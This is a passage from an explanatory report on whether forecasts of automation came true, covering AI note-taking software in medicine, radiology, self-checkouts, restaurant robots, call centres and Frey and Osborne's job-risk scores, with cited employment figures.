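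Few of the saved minutes have become extra appointments. In Singapore, total time per patient did not change significantly, though doctors spent more of the consultation looking at the patient (77.1%, up from 69.6%). In the American study, users saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%. At that rate, a health system would need to give the software to nearly 60 clinicians to add as many appointments as one more clinician would.

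The software seems to help doctors more by making their work less tiring. In Wisconsin, 35.4% of clinicians had high work exhaustion with the software, compared with 56.1% without it. That may explain why adoption has been fast despite modest savings. The Wisconsin health system has extended the software from the 66 clinicians in the trial to 556, and the software now drafts 64.2% of the notes it is suitable for.

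The software has also replaced some people there. Before it was introduced, 250 of the system's clinicians used "virtual scribes", who take notes remotely. Only 35 still do, and Afshar and Baumann put the saving at $4.4 million. They don't say how many scribes lost work, but the software clearly displaced people whose whole job was writing notes, rather than doctors.

England's National Health Service is also adopting the software quickly. Morris, Shand and colleagues are studying four hospital and mental health trusts, partly to find out how staff use any time they save (*Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England*, 2026). The researchers expect to publish their findings in February 2027.

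### The end of radiology

The most famous forecast about a medical job came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although "it might be 10 years".

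The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, rightly separates the prediction from the advice. The prediction was about what software would be able to do, and it gave dates of 2021 and 2026. The advice made sense only if better software would also reduce the need for radiologists.

The prediction came true early for narrow tasks. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites CheXNet, a model released in 2017 that could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Models were less reliable in ordinary conditions. According to a summary of her article by Slashdot, a technology news site, their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points when they are used at a different hospital, and only 48% of radiologists use AI at all.

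Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade. Hinton's advice had implied a decline. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026, a recruitment platform counted 7,469 advertised posts, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis and that radiologists will work with AI.

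A Swedish trial of breast screening shows how software can take over much of the reading of mammograms without making radiologists redundant. Two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. In the trial, which included about 106,000 women, software rated the risk in each image, and most images then went to only one radiologist. In the interim results, reading workload fell by 44%. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and their false alarm rate was no higher. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

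The saving came from dropping second readings, and a radiologist still looked at every image. As long as a radiologist has to do so, the workload cannot fall by more than half. Places where only one radiologist reads each scan cannot save work this way.

Radiologists also spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, according to the Slashdot summary, and much of the rest talking to patients, teaching and doing administrative work. If software cut all image reading by 44%, as it did for the Swedish mammograms, it would save them about 16% of their working time. But American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If their other work grew at the same rate, they would have about 5% more work than in 2018, even with the software. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that AI has added to demand by making scans cheaper and faster to produce.

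Britain also has a shortage of radiologists. In 2024 its radiology workforce grew by 4.7%, while demand for CT and MRI scans grew by 8%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census*. The college's *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* put the shortfall at 32%, or more than 2,300 full-time consultants. This is the gap between the existing workforce and the college's estimate of need, not a count of vacancies. Some hospitals cannot fill it because they have stopped hiring. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce* reports that 36% of radiology departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, up from 19% a year earlier.

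Despite those freezes, the hospitals still needed the work done and were paying other radiologists to do it, so the freezes weren't a sign that AI was replacing radiologists. The health service spent a record £362 million in 2025 on short-term cover for the shortage, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*. Two-thirds of that went to private companies that read scans remotely.

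Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. American radiologists typically spend five or six years in residency, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have run out around 2022. Hospitals ignored the advice, but it may have influenced some students. A young doctor writing in the New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

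The profession's own forecasts erred in the other direction. The Royal College had warned that, without more trainees and better retention, Britain would be short of 44% of the radiologists it needed by 2025, according to *NHS needs thousands more radiologists to keep patients safe* in Clinical Services Journal. The actual shortfall was 32%. The College had assumed that nothing would be done, and the workforce has since grown, so the gap may reflect recruitment as much as a forecasting error.

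## Did machines take over in shops, restaurants, hotels and call centres?

Much of the work in shops, restaurants, hotels and call centres is more routine than care work. A cashier repeats the same few movements all day, and many people who ring their bank want the same few things, which is why researchers have rated cashiers and even waiters among the easiest workers to replace. These businesses bought a lot of machines, but the ones that spread furthest in shops and restaurants mostly shift the work to customers, and many of the robots meant to do the work themselves are no longer in use. Call centre jobs, however, have started to disappear in rich countries, and AI is probably one of the causes.

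Handing work to customers is much easier than automating it. At a self-checkout, the customer finds the barcode, scans it, weighs the onions and packs the bag, while the machine adds up the prices and takes the money. The shop employs less labour, but the total amount of human work hardly changes. A machine that did the cashier's whole job would have to pick up a loose pepper and recognise it. The spread of self-checkouts is therefore not evidence that machines can now do shop work.

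### Shops

Kroger, an American supermarket chain, tried self-checkout near Atlanta in 1986, and most large supermarkets in rich countries now have it. The United States had about 3.6 million cashiers in 2019 and 3.09 million in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Online shopping explains some of that fall, but self-checkout has almost certainly contributed, even though it leaves most of the cashier's work to the customer. In *Occupations with the largest job declines*, the bureau projects a slow further decline of 6.5% by 2035, though the 200,600 jobs lost would be the most in any American occupation.

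Theft and customers' scanning mistakes have limited the savings from self-checkouts. The criminologist Adrian Beck estimated in 2022 that self-checkouts caused as much as 23% of retailers' unexplained losses. Shops still need staff to check ages, clear errors and watch for thieves. Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, took self-checkouts out of all but two of its 28 shops in 2023. Dollar General, an American discount chain, removed them from about 12,000 shops in the first half of 2024, and Target limited them to customers with ten items or fewer in most of its shops. Most big supermarkets kept theirs, presumably because the machines save more in wages than the shops lose in stock.

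Amazon tried to remove the checkout without making customers scan their own goods. In the Amazon Go shop it opened to the public in Seattle in 2018, cameras and shelf sensors tracked what people picked up, and Amazon charged them when they left. That September, Bloomberg reported that Amazon was considering as many as 3,000 such shops by 2021. Amazon never firmly committed to the plan, and it had at most a few dozen of the shops at any time.

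The system also relied on workers whom shoppers could not see. The Information, a technology news site, reported that about 1,000 workers in India helped run it and reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this, saying the workers mainly labelled images to train the software and checked only a small minority of purchases. In 2024 Amazon removed the system from most of its larger Amazon Fresh supermarkets and offered trolleys that add up the shopping as customers put it in.

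In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close both chains (Parrish, 2026, *Amazon Fresh grocery stores closing, including 2 on LI*). Parrish's later article, *Former Amazon Fresh supermarket on Long Island to become Whole Foods*, reports that the 57 remaining Fresh supermarkets shut during the year. The closures are weaker evidence against cashierless shopping than they seem, because Amazon was retreating from an expensive attempt to run its own grocery shops and most Fresh supermarkets had already stopped using the cameras. Amazon still sells the system to other companies for small shops in stadiums, airports and hospitals. These shops have a narrow range, high prices and customers in a hurry, so the system has fewer difficult sales to work out and avoiding a queue is worth more.

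### Restaurants

In 2016 Ed Rensi, a former head of McDonald's in the United States, argued that a $35,000 robotic arm was cheaper than paying someone $15 an hour to bag chips, and that a higher minimum wage would destroy a huge number of jobs. McDonald's did put touchscreen kiosks in most of its American restaurants over the next few years. But the kiosks only let customers enter their own orders, and workers still had to cook and pack the meals. Restaurants used much of the time saved to bring food to tables and handle delivery orders. In May 2025 the United States still had 3.9 million fast food and counter workers, the same as its number of shop assistants.

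Robots that cook have done much worse than kiosks. Flippy, a robotic arm made by Miso Robotics, started turning burgers at a CaliBurger restaurant in California in March 2018. The chain planned to have it in 50 restaurants by the end of 2019, but took it off the job within days because the staff preparing the burgers needed more training to match its timing. Only a handful of restaurants had the robot by the deadline. Miso later concentrated on deep frying, which involves lowering and raising a basket and requires little coordination with staff.

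Zume, a Californian company that used robots to make pizza, raised $375 million from the investor SoftBank in 2018. Its machines spread the sauce and moved pizzas into the oven, while people added the toppings. Despite this funding, Zume gave up pizza in January 2020 and closed in 2023. A restaurant that automates two of five steps still has to employ someone for the other three, and that person often has time to do all five.

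Voice ordering at drive-throughs is a fairer test of automation because customers order as they always have, but software takes the order instead of an employee. McDonald's began testing it at about ten Chicago restaurants in 2021. Its chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, said that the software got about 85% of orders right and that staff had to step in for roughly one in five. He also warned that going from ten restaurants to 14,000 would be a big leap. McDonald's expanded the trial to more than 100 restaurants with IBM, but ended it in 2024 because of accuracy problems, according to Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026).

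Some early systems depended on hidden workers, as Amazon's shops did. Presto, which supplied voice ordering to several American chains, disclosed in 2023 that people in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. Restaurants that bought such a system had moved much of their order-taking abroad instead of automating it.

The software has since improved, and chains are using it more widely. In 2024 Taco Bell's owner said that hundreds of the chain's drive-throughs would have voice ordering by the end of the year. More than 500 had it by August 2025, so the forecast was about right, but by then videos of absurd orders had made the company more cautious about where to use it. *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026) reports that it was in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states by July 2026. That is little more than a tenth of Taco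 Bell's American restaurants.

Checkers & Rally's, a smaller burger chain, takes 1.1 million orders a month with voice AI. The share that needs help from staff has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). McDonald's is trying again too. In June, ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) reported that the chain was testing a system called ArchIQ, which also tracks stock and weighs bags before they leave the window. The American rollout should start in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). That would be six years after the first trial. People who expected software to take drive-through orders by the early 2020s were probably right that the work would shift to software, but they expected it too soon.

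Automating order-taking does not necessarily mean fewer jobs, because workers who take orders usually pour drinks and pack bags as well. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) reports that Taco Bell promotes its system by saying staff quit less often where they no longer have to take every order over a headset. The comparison comes from the company, and the restaurants with AI may differ in other ways, but the promotion suggests that Taco Bell is using the software partly to keep workers.

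### The robot hotel

The Henn na Hotel opened in 2015 at a theme park near Nagasaki, with robot dinosaurs at the reception desk. Hideo Sawada, whose company built it, wanted robots to eventually do more than 90% of the work. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2019 that the hotel had removed more than half of its 243 robots.

Many of the robots had created work. Each bedroom had a doll meant to answer questions, and one kept waking a guest to ask what he wanted because it registered his snoring as a request. The dinosaur robots could not photocopy passports, so staff did it. The luggage robots could reach only about two dozen of the roughly 100 rooms, and broke down in rain or snow. Some robots were old and would have been expensive to replace.

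The hotel was less of a failure than its reputation suggests. According to the company, it opened with about 30 staff for 72 rooms and later ran twice as many rooms with seven staff. Self-check-in screens probably account for more of that reduction than the robots that made the hotel famous. The company has since opened more hotels under the same name, with robots at reception largely as an attraction. Sawada set no firm date for his 90% target, so the hotel did not miss a deadline.

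### Gartner's $80 billion

Call-centre work is almost entirely verbal, so automating it does not require robots. In August 2022 the research and advisory company Gartner (2022) predicted that conversational AI (chatbots and their spoken equivalents) would cut call-centre labour costs by $80 billion in 2026. It also expected software to automate 10% of interactions by then, up from 1.6%. Few forecasts in this field are as specific as this one, and the year it covers has now arrived.

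The $80 billion saving looks too high even beside Gartner's own figures. Gartner put the number of call-centre agents worldwide at about 17 million. If automating a tenth of interactions saves a tenth of labour costs, total labour costs would have to be $800 billion, or about $47,000 per agent. That is roughly the average pay of an American customer service representative, which was $46,590 in May 2025, but many agents work in countries where pay is far lower. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports that agents in the Philippines earn between $243 and $1,948 a month. Gartner may have expected the rest of the saving to come from partial automation, since it thought that software that collects a caller's name, policy number and reason for ringing could save up to a third of an agent's time on a call.

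Nobody has published a worldwide total of the savings, but employment figures allow a rough check. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, puts the number of call-centre workers 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Applying that percentage to Gartner's 17 million gives about 900,000 lost jobs. Even if AI caused the whole fall and every lost job had paid an American wage, the saving would be about $42 billion.

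Employers also save money on people they never hire. Suppose that without AI the number of agents would have kept growing by 3% a year after the peak. By mid-2026 there would have been about 2.2 million more jobs than there were, and each would have to cost about $36,000 for the saving to reach $80 billion. That would require most of the missing jobs to be in rich countries and AI to account for nearly all of them. Labour costs probably did fall, but by less than Gartner forecast.

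Gartner's forecast of one in ten interactions may well have come true, although there is no worldwide count of those either. Gartner made it three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the technology probably turned out better than Gartner had assumed. The savings still appear to have fallen short, so weak software can't be the whole explanation.

Gartner's later surveys suggest that many companies used the time saved to serve more customers. Of 321 customer service managers Gartner (2025) surveyed that October, 20% had cut the number of agents because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing steady and handled more work. But Gartner (2026) published further results from a survey of 321 managers that autumn, in which 31% had made or were planning AI-related layoffs by early 2027, and 63% were shrinking their workforce gradually by not replacing people who left. These results are consistent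 with the earlier ones only if many of the 63% were describing plans. More than 80% expected to reduce the number of agents, according to Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths* (2025).

Customer service spending is also shifting towards AI. Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 managers in April and May 2026 and found that AI spending had risen by 38% while total customer service budgets had grown by only 2%. Managers were covering part of the difference with money for labour. The 20% figure is more than a year old, and the true share is probably higher now.

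### Klarna and other reversals

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claim about replacing agents. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer service chats. The company estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and would improve its profit by $40 million that year. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11.

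In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. It began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept the assistant, although many articles presented the change as the failure of the whole experiment. That November it said that the software was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The savings were real, but Klarna had overestimated how much service it could leave to software. Most of the people affected worked for outside suppliers, so they would not have been counted among Klarna's own staff.

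In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The union objected that calls were rising and that managers were answering phones. The bank apologised in August and let the workers keep their jobs.

Salesforce, an American software company, has not reversed its cuts. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service roles, as Rogelberg reports. That is far more than in the Australian case, but embarrassing reversals attract attention out of proportion to the number of jobs involved.

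Gartner now expects reversals to be common. In June 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that half of the organisations planning large cuts to customer service would abandon them by 2027, and ITPro's *Digital first, but not digital only* links the reversals to customer complaints and poor returns. In February 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had blamed AI for cuts would rehire people for similar work by 2027, "under different job titles". That will be hard to check, because almost any new post in customer service could count. Gartner has also changed its view of costs. In January 2026 Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2030 AI would cost more than $3 for each problem it resolved, more than many agents in low-wage countries. There is as much reason to doubt these forecasts as the one for $80 billion.

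### Where the jobs are going

The employment figures point in different directions depending on the country.

| Place | Workers counted | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Customer service representatives | 2.60 million, May 2025 | Down 9.2% in two years |
| Philippines | Contact-centre workers | 1.68 million, 2025 | Up about 3.7% in a year |
| World | Call-centre workers | Revelio Labs gives a percentage | Down 5.3% since December 2023 |

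The United States lost about 263,000 customer service representative jobs in two years, from a starting total of 2,858,710 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. In the second of those years the occupation shrank by 4.8% while total employment grew by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Each of the Bureau's annual estimates combines surveys from three years, which tends to smooth out sudden changes, so the true fall may have been faster. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* also puts advertised customer service jobs about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, although job advertisements in general are above theirs.

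Causes other than AI are also possible. Customer service representatives also work in shops and insurance offices, and some employers have moved these jobs abroad. Others have customers do the work themselves, for example by changing a delivery address in an app instead of asking an agent to do it. In its guide to the occupation, *Customer Service Representatives*, the bureau mentions both this kind of self-service and automation when explaining why it expects employment to fall.

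Contact centres in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This growth conflicts with a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that customer support jobs would be "totally gone", quoted in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026). Altman gave no year, so he could still be right. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, argues that AI is creating jobs in Philippine call centres, because cheaper calls lead companies to buy more of them. Rogelberg quotes his figure of 2 million call-centre workers, but that seems to cover the whole Philippine outsourcing industry, which had about 1.9 million workers, including people who do accounting and software.

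Slok's argument is plausible for any one country, but it does not fit the world figures. Moving jobs from Ohio to Manila leaves the global total unchanged, and that total has fallen. In Revelio Labs' 70 quarterly readings since 2009, the number of workers was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries and then reached others. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but after ChatGPT appeared it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slowdown would not produce that split. Timing alone cannot prove that AI caused the decline, but AI is the most likely explanation for at least part of it.

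Better software could reduce the number of agents a call centre needs without fully automating their work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer support agents resolve 15% more problems per hour, which The Straits Times cites as a reason for optimism. At that rate, a company could resolve the same number of problems with 13% fewer agents. Whether jobs grow or shrink depends on how much more customer support companies want to pay for.

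The Philippine industry had hoped to employ 2.5 million people by 2028 but now expects to employ between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, according to *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026). The low end of that range is below current employment. The Straits Times says the old target was always ambitious because it needed growth of 9.6% a year, and that proposed American laws against moving call centres abroad may also discourage hiring. But CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is beginning to replace tasks in both countries.

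Call centres are therefore the clearest case here of a forecast coming true late. Predictions that agents would vanish were wrong, and Gartner's figure was probably too large, but call centres are losing jobs at an increasing rate. Official forecasts may even understate the losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the United States to lose 141,800 customer service representatives between 2025 and 2035, but its own survey recorded a loss of 130,180 in the year to May 2025.

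## Did the jobs that were expected to go actually shrink?

Most occupations that researchers had rated as easy to automate kept growing, though more slowly than others. The United States has fewer cashiers and customer service representatives than it had a few years ago, but more radiologists than it had a decade ago. These counts are weak evidence of why an occupation shrank. Comparing workplaces that bought machines with similar ones that did not gives better evidence, and Japanese nursing homes with robots do not appear to employ fewer people than those without.

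### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

The best-known ratings come from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne. They estimated how likely it was that computers and robots could do the whole of each American occupation, and concluded that 47% of jobs were at high risk.

Frey and Osborne began with O*NET, an American government database that describes what people in each occupation do and which abilities they need. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if up-to-date equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. They labelled only occupations they felt sure about. Cashiers, dishwashers and fast-food cooks got a 1, while nurses, childcare workers and waiters got a 0.

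Next they chose nine O*NET ratings for things that machines did badly. Three concern perception and handling objects: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often people work in cramped spaces. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stand for creativity. The other four stand for social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the 1s and 0s from the nine ratings. It gives each occupation a score f and converts the score into a probability:

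P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 3.5 gives 0.97. Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to 702 occupations, including the original 70, and added up the jobs in every occupation with a probability above 0.7. These made up 47% of American employment. Another 19% of jobs had probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% were below 0.3.

To check the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the 70 occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the one labelled 1 higher about 89% of the time. This was good evidence that the researchers had labelled the occupations consistently, but not that the labels were correct, because nobody had yet automated most of the jobs.

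The classifier's results also differed from some of the labels. Frey and Osborne intended this, because they expected some of their labels to be wrong, but some of the results were strange. They had judged that machines could not do a waiter's whole job, but the classifier gave waiters a 0.94 probability of automation. It gave barbers 0.80 and hairdressers 0.11. It gave personal care aides 0.74 and home health aides 0.39, although both spend much of their time helping people wash, dress and eat at home. The nine ratings used to describe each job were evidently too few for some jobs.

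The cut-off at 0.7 magnifies such oddities. Hotel housekeepers, at 0.69, add nothing to the 47%, while every personal care aide counts in full.

### What the 47% did not mean

Frey and Osborne estimated the potential for automation. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", they wrote, and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public acceptance and any new jobs that technology might create. They suggested a period of "perhaps a decade or two" but did not commit to it.

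Frey and Osborne are less careful elsewhere in "The Future of Employment", where they treat the probabilities as a rough timeline and expect computers to replace people in the highest-rated occupations relatively soon. Readers who took the 47% as a forecast misread the paper's caveats, but these passages partly encouraged that reading.

The Nomura Research Institute, a Japanese consultancy, worked with Frey and Osborne on a similar estimate for Japan. In December 2015 it announced that machines would probably be technically able to replace 49% of the country's workers within 10 to 20 years. Ten years later, more people work in Japan, though that does not refute an estimate of what is technically possible.

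### The scores after twelve years

The probabilities can still be compared with what happened to the jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million cashiers, 2.7 million registered nurses and 2.4 million waiters in May 2013. Nursing assistants do most of the hands-on care in American nursing homes. The Bureau's latest estimate, in *Nursing Assistants Week recognizes the third-largest healthcare occupation* (2025), is that about 918,000 of them, nearly two-thirds of the total, work in nursing homes and general hospitals.

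| Occupation | Probability of automation | US jobs in 2013 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 0.009 | 2.7 million | 3.4 million (2025) |
| Home health aides | 0.39 | About 0.8 million | 4.3 million together with personal care aides (2025) |
| Personal care aides | 0.74 | About 1.1 million | See home health aides |
| Nursing assistants | Not rated | About 1.4 million | About 1.4 million (2024) |
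| Waiters | 0.94 | 2.4 million | About 2.3 million (2024) |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | 3.3 million | 3.1 million (2025) |

Total employment in the same survey grew by about 17% between 2013 and 2025, so even occupations that held steady became a smaller share of the workforce. The extremes of the ranking look sensible, since the number of nurses rose by about a quarter while the number of cashiers fell. But there were more cashiers in 2019 (about 3.6 million) than when Frey and Osborne published their paper six years earlier, the opposite of what the score implied. The number of retail salespersons, with a probability of 0.92, fell from 4.5 million to 3.9 million, probably more because of online shopping than because of machines in shops.

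The ranking was least accurate for home care. It placed personal care aides above the high-risk line, but the combined number of personal care and home health aides has more than doubled, and they now form the largest occupation in the country, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Some of the growth may come from how the survey counts workers. It leaves out people employed directly by private households, so a carer who moves from a family's payroll to an agency's appears as a new job. But this is unlikely to explain more than two million extra workers.

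Frey and Osborne gave customer service representatives a probability of automation of only 0.55, well below that of personal care aides, but the representatives are the ones now losing jobs quickly. Frey and Osborne thought conversation would remain difficult for computers, and pointed out that chatbots kept failing to pass as human in an annual contest. They also expected people's advantage in mobility and dexterity to shrink, citing the market for household robots, which was growing by about 20% a year. Their list of obstacles was reasonable, but they misjudged which would be overcome first, as software could hold a conversation long before any robot could dress a frail person.

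### Why another estimate was only 9%

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different things, and that even high-risk occupations often contain many tasks that are hard to automate. They used workers' survey answers about their tasks to estimate that 9% of jobs in 21 countries were automatable, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

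One bookkeeper may spend all day entering invoices, while another spends half of it explaining the accounts to the owner of a small firm. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks as a whole a 0.98 probability of automation, which puts both above the 0.7 threshold for high risk. If explaining the accounts brings the second bookkeeper's own probability below 0.7, a count of individual jobs includes only the first. Arntz and her colleagues found that a large majority of workers in occupations rated high-risk were more like the second.

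This describes jobs better, but it does not establish what machines can do. Arntz and her colleagues used Frey and Osborne's probabilities to work out which tasks make a job automatable, so their estimate still depends on the same 70 labels. It also counts only jobs that are almost fully automatable. A job that loses a third of its tasks is not counted in the 9%, although an employer with three such workers might then need only two.

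### The OECD's check

A few years later, in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, the OECD economists Georgieff and Milanez (2021) tested ratings of this type against real employment figures. They used the OECD's risk estimates, which put 14% of jobs at high risk, and followed employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in every country. Across 38 broad occupations, it grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half and 18% in the safer half.

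So the ratings did give some indication of where jobs would grow. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), a summary of the research, calls them good predictors, but that somewhat overstates the evidence. The safer half consists largely of managers, professionals and technicians, whose numbers had been rising for decades. A forecaster who ignored automation and extended the old trends might have done about as well. The averages also give small occupations as much weight as large ones.

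A gap of 12 percentage points over seven years is also a slow change. If the two halves had started with equal numbers of workers, the riskier half's share of jobs would have fallen from 50% to 47%.

The ratings were much less useful within service work, and would have been a poor guide to which service workers to retrain. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with 50.1% of their jobs in danger, but their numbers grew faster than those of any other group except information technology professionals. Personal care workers had slightly below-average risk and grew faster than average. Sales workers had almost the same risk as personal care workers, but were among the few groups whose numbers fell.

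Countries with more jobs at risk of automation did not have slower employment growth, and neither did countries that installed more industrial robots. The OECD suggests that automation raised productivity and lowered prices, so customers bought more and firms needed more workers. Recovery from the financial crisis also lifted employment over those years. However, jobs at higher risk became slightly less stable. A risk 10 percentage points higher was associated with a fall of about a month in average job tenure, after adjusting for workers' age.

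### Scores for language models

These ratings predate the language models behind today's chatbots, so researchers have built new exposure scores. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built around one, could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. They estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% at least half. Halving the time a task takes is much easier than doing a whole job, so someone with a high score might lose the job or might keep it and get twice as much done.

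Early checks of AI exposure found little effect on the number of jobs. *Artificial intelligence and employment* (Georgieff and Hyee, 2021) used an exposure score from before chatbots and found no clear link with employment growth overall. Among occupations that use computers heavily, the more exposed ones grew faster. Humlum and Vestergaard later linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no detectable effect of chatbots on either up to the end of 2024, and could rule out average effects of more than about 2%.

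That result is now two years old, and the software has improved a great deal since. Call centres have continued to lose workers, and young people in exposed jobs may be faring worse too. The new scores also rate desk and telephone work as more exposed than hands-on care, which fits recent American employment figures better than Frey and Osborne's ranking did. But these scores were built with knowledge of what language models can do, so matching the figures is a much easier test for them than it was for earlier scores.

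### Robots and staffing in Japanese nursing homes

Figures for whole occupations combine workplaces that have machines with those that do not. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) separated the two using a 2017 national survey of care providers. An updated paper under the same title, with a fourth author (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), analyses the same survey, so it too covers early robots rather than recent ones.

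Of the 857 nursing homes in the sample, 26% had at least one robot. Monitoring devices were the most common, in 14.9% of homes, followed by transfer aids in 7.7%. Homes with robots employed an average of 48 care workers, compared with 40 in homes without. This difference proves little, because the homes with robots were also larger, had more very frail residents and were more likely to have a personnel manager. After allowing for such factors, homes with robots had about 4% more care workers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

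Homes with and without robots could still differ in other ways. A home that can't find staff may buy robots to make up for the shortage, which would make robots appear to reduce staffing. Robots could also appear to increase staffing if well-run homes both buy them and attract workers. The researchers therefore looked for something that led some homes to buy robots but had no other connection with staffing, and chose subsidies. From 2015, some of Japan's 47 prefectures began paying part of the price of care robots, typically half, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. In 2017, prefectures' plans ranged from no subsidised robots to more than one per nursing home.

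To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose the share of homes with robots is 10 percentage points higher in prefectures with generous subsidy plans, and the average home there has 3% more carers. If the subsidies affect staffing only by getting homes to buy robots, the whole 3% must come from the extra tenth of homes that have them. Robots must therefore have raised the number of carers in those homes by about 30% on average. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, with the subsidy plan as the instrument.

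The actual estimates are about that size. The paper reports 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. These figures are differences in logarithms read directly as percentages, and converting them exactly gives somewhat larger effects, as shown in this table.

| Outcome in homes with robots | Comparison with controls | Estimate from subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 4% more, not significant | 32% more |
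| Nurses | 7% more | 47% more |
| All regular employees | 5% more, not significant | 4% fewer, not significant |
| Non-regular care workers | 8% more, not significant | Almost three times as many |
| Manager says keeping staff is a problem | 2 points less likely, not significant | 26 points less likely |

Regular employees have permanent contracts and mostly work full time. Non-regular employees have temporary or part-time contracts with fewer benefits, and the whole increase was among them. Eggleston and colleagues think monitoring robots may have made part-time work easier to organise.

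The survey found an increase in employees but did not record their hours, and the researchers acknowledge that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed. A home that replaces one full-time carer with two half-time carers, for example, has more employees working the same total hours.

The 2021 version also found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses. Eggleston and colleagues suggested that monitors had reduced the burden of night work, and therefore the extra pay nurses earned for it. Whether a nurse welcomed that change might depend on how much she needed the money. The finding is no longer in the abstract of the 2026 version, and average pay was almost the same for nurses in homes with and without robots.

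### How far to trust the subsidy comparison

The subsidies clearly led homes to buy robots. Going from no planned robots to one per nursing home raised the chance that a home had a robot by about 43 percentage points. Prefectures with and without subsidies looked similar in ageing, unemployment and shortages of carers. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures had subsidies, so the differences in 2017 may largely reflect which governments moved first. Using the 2016 plans gave similar results.

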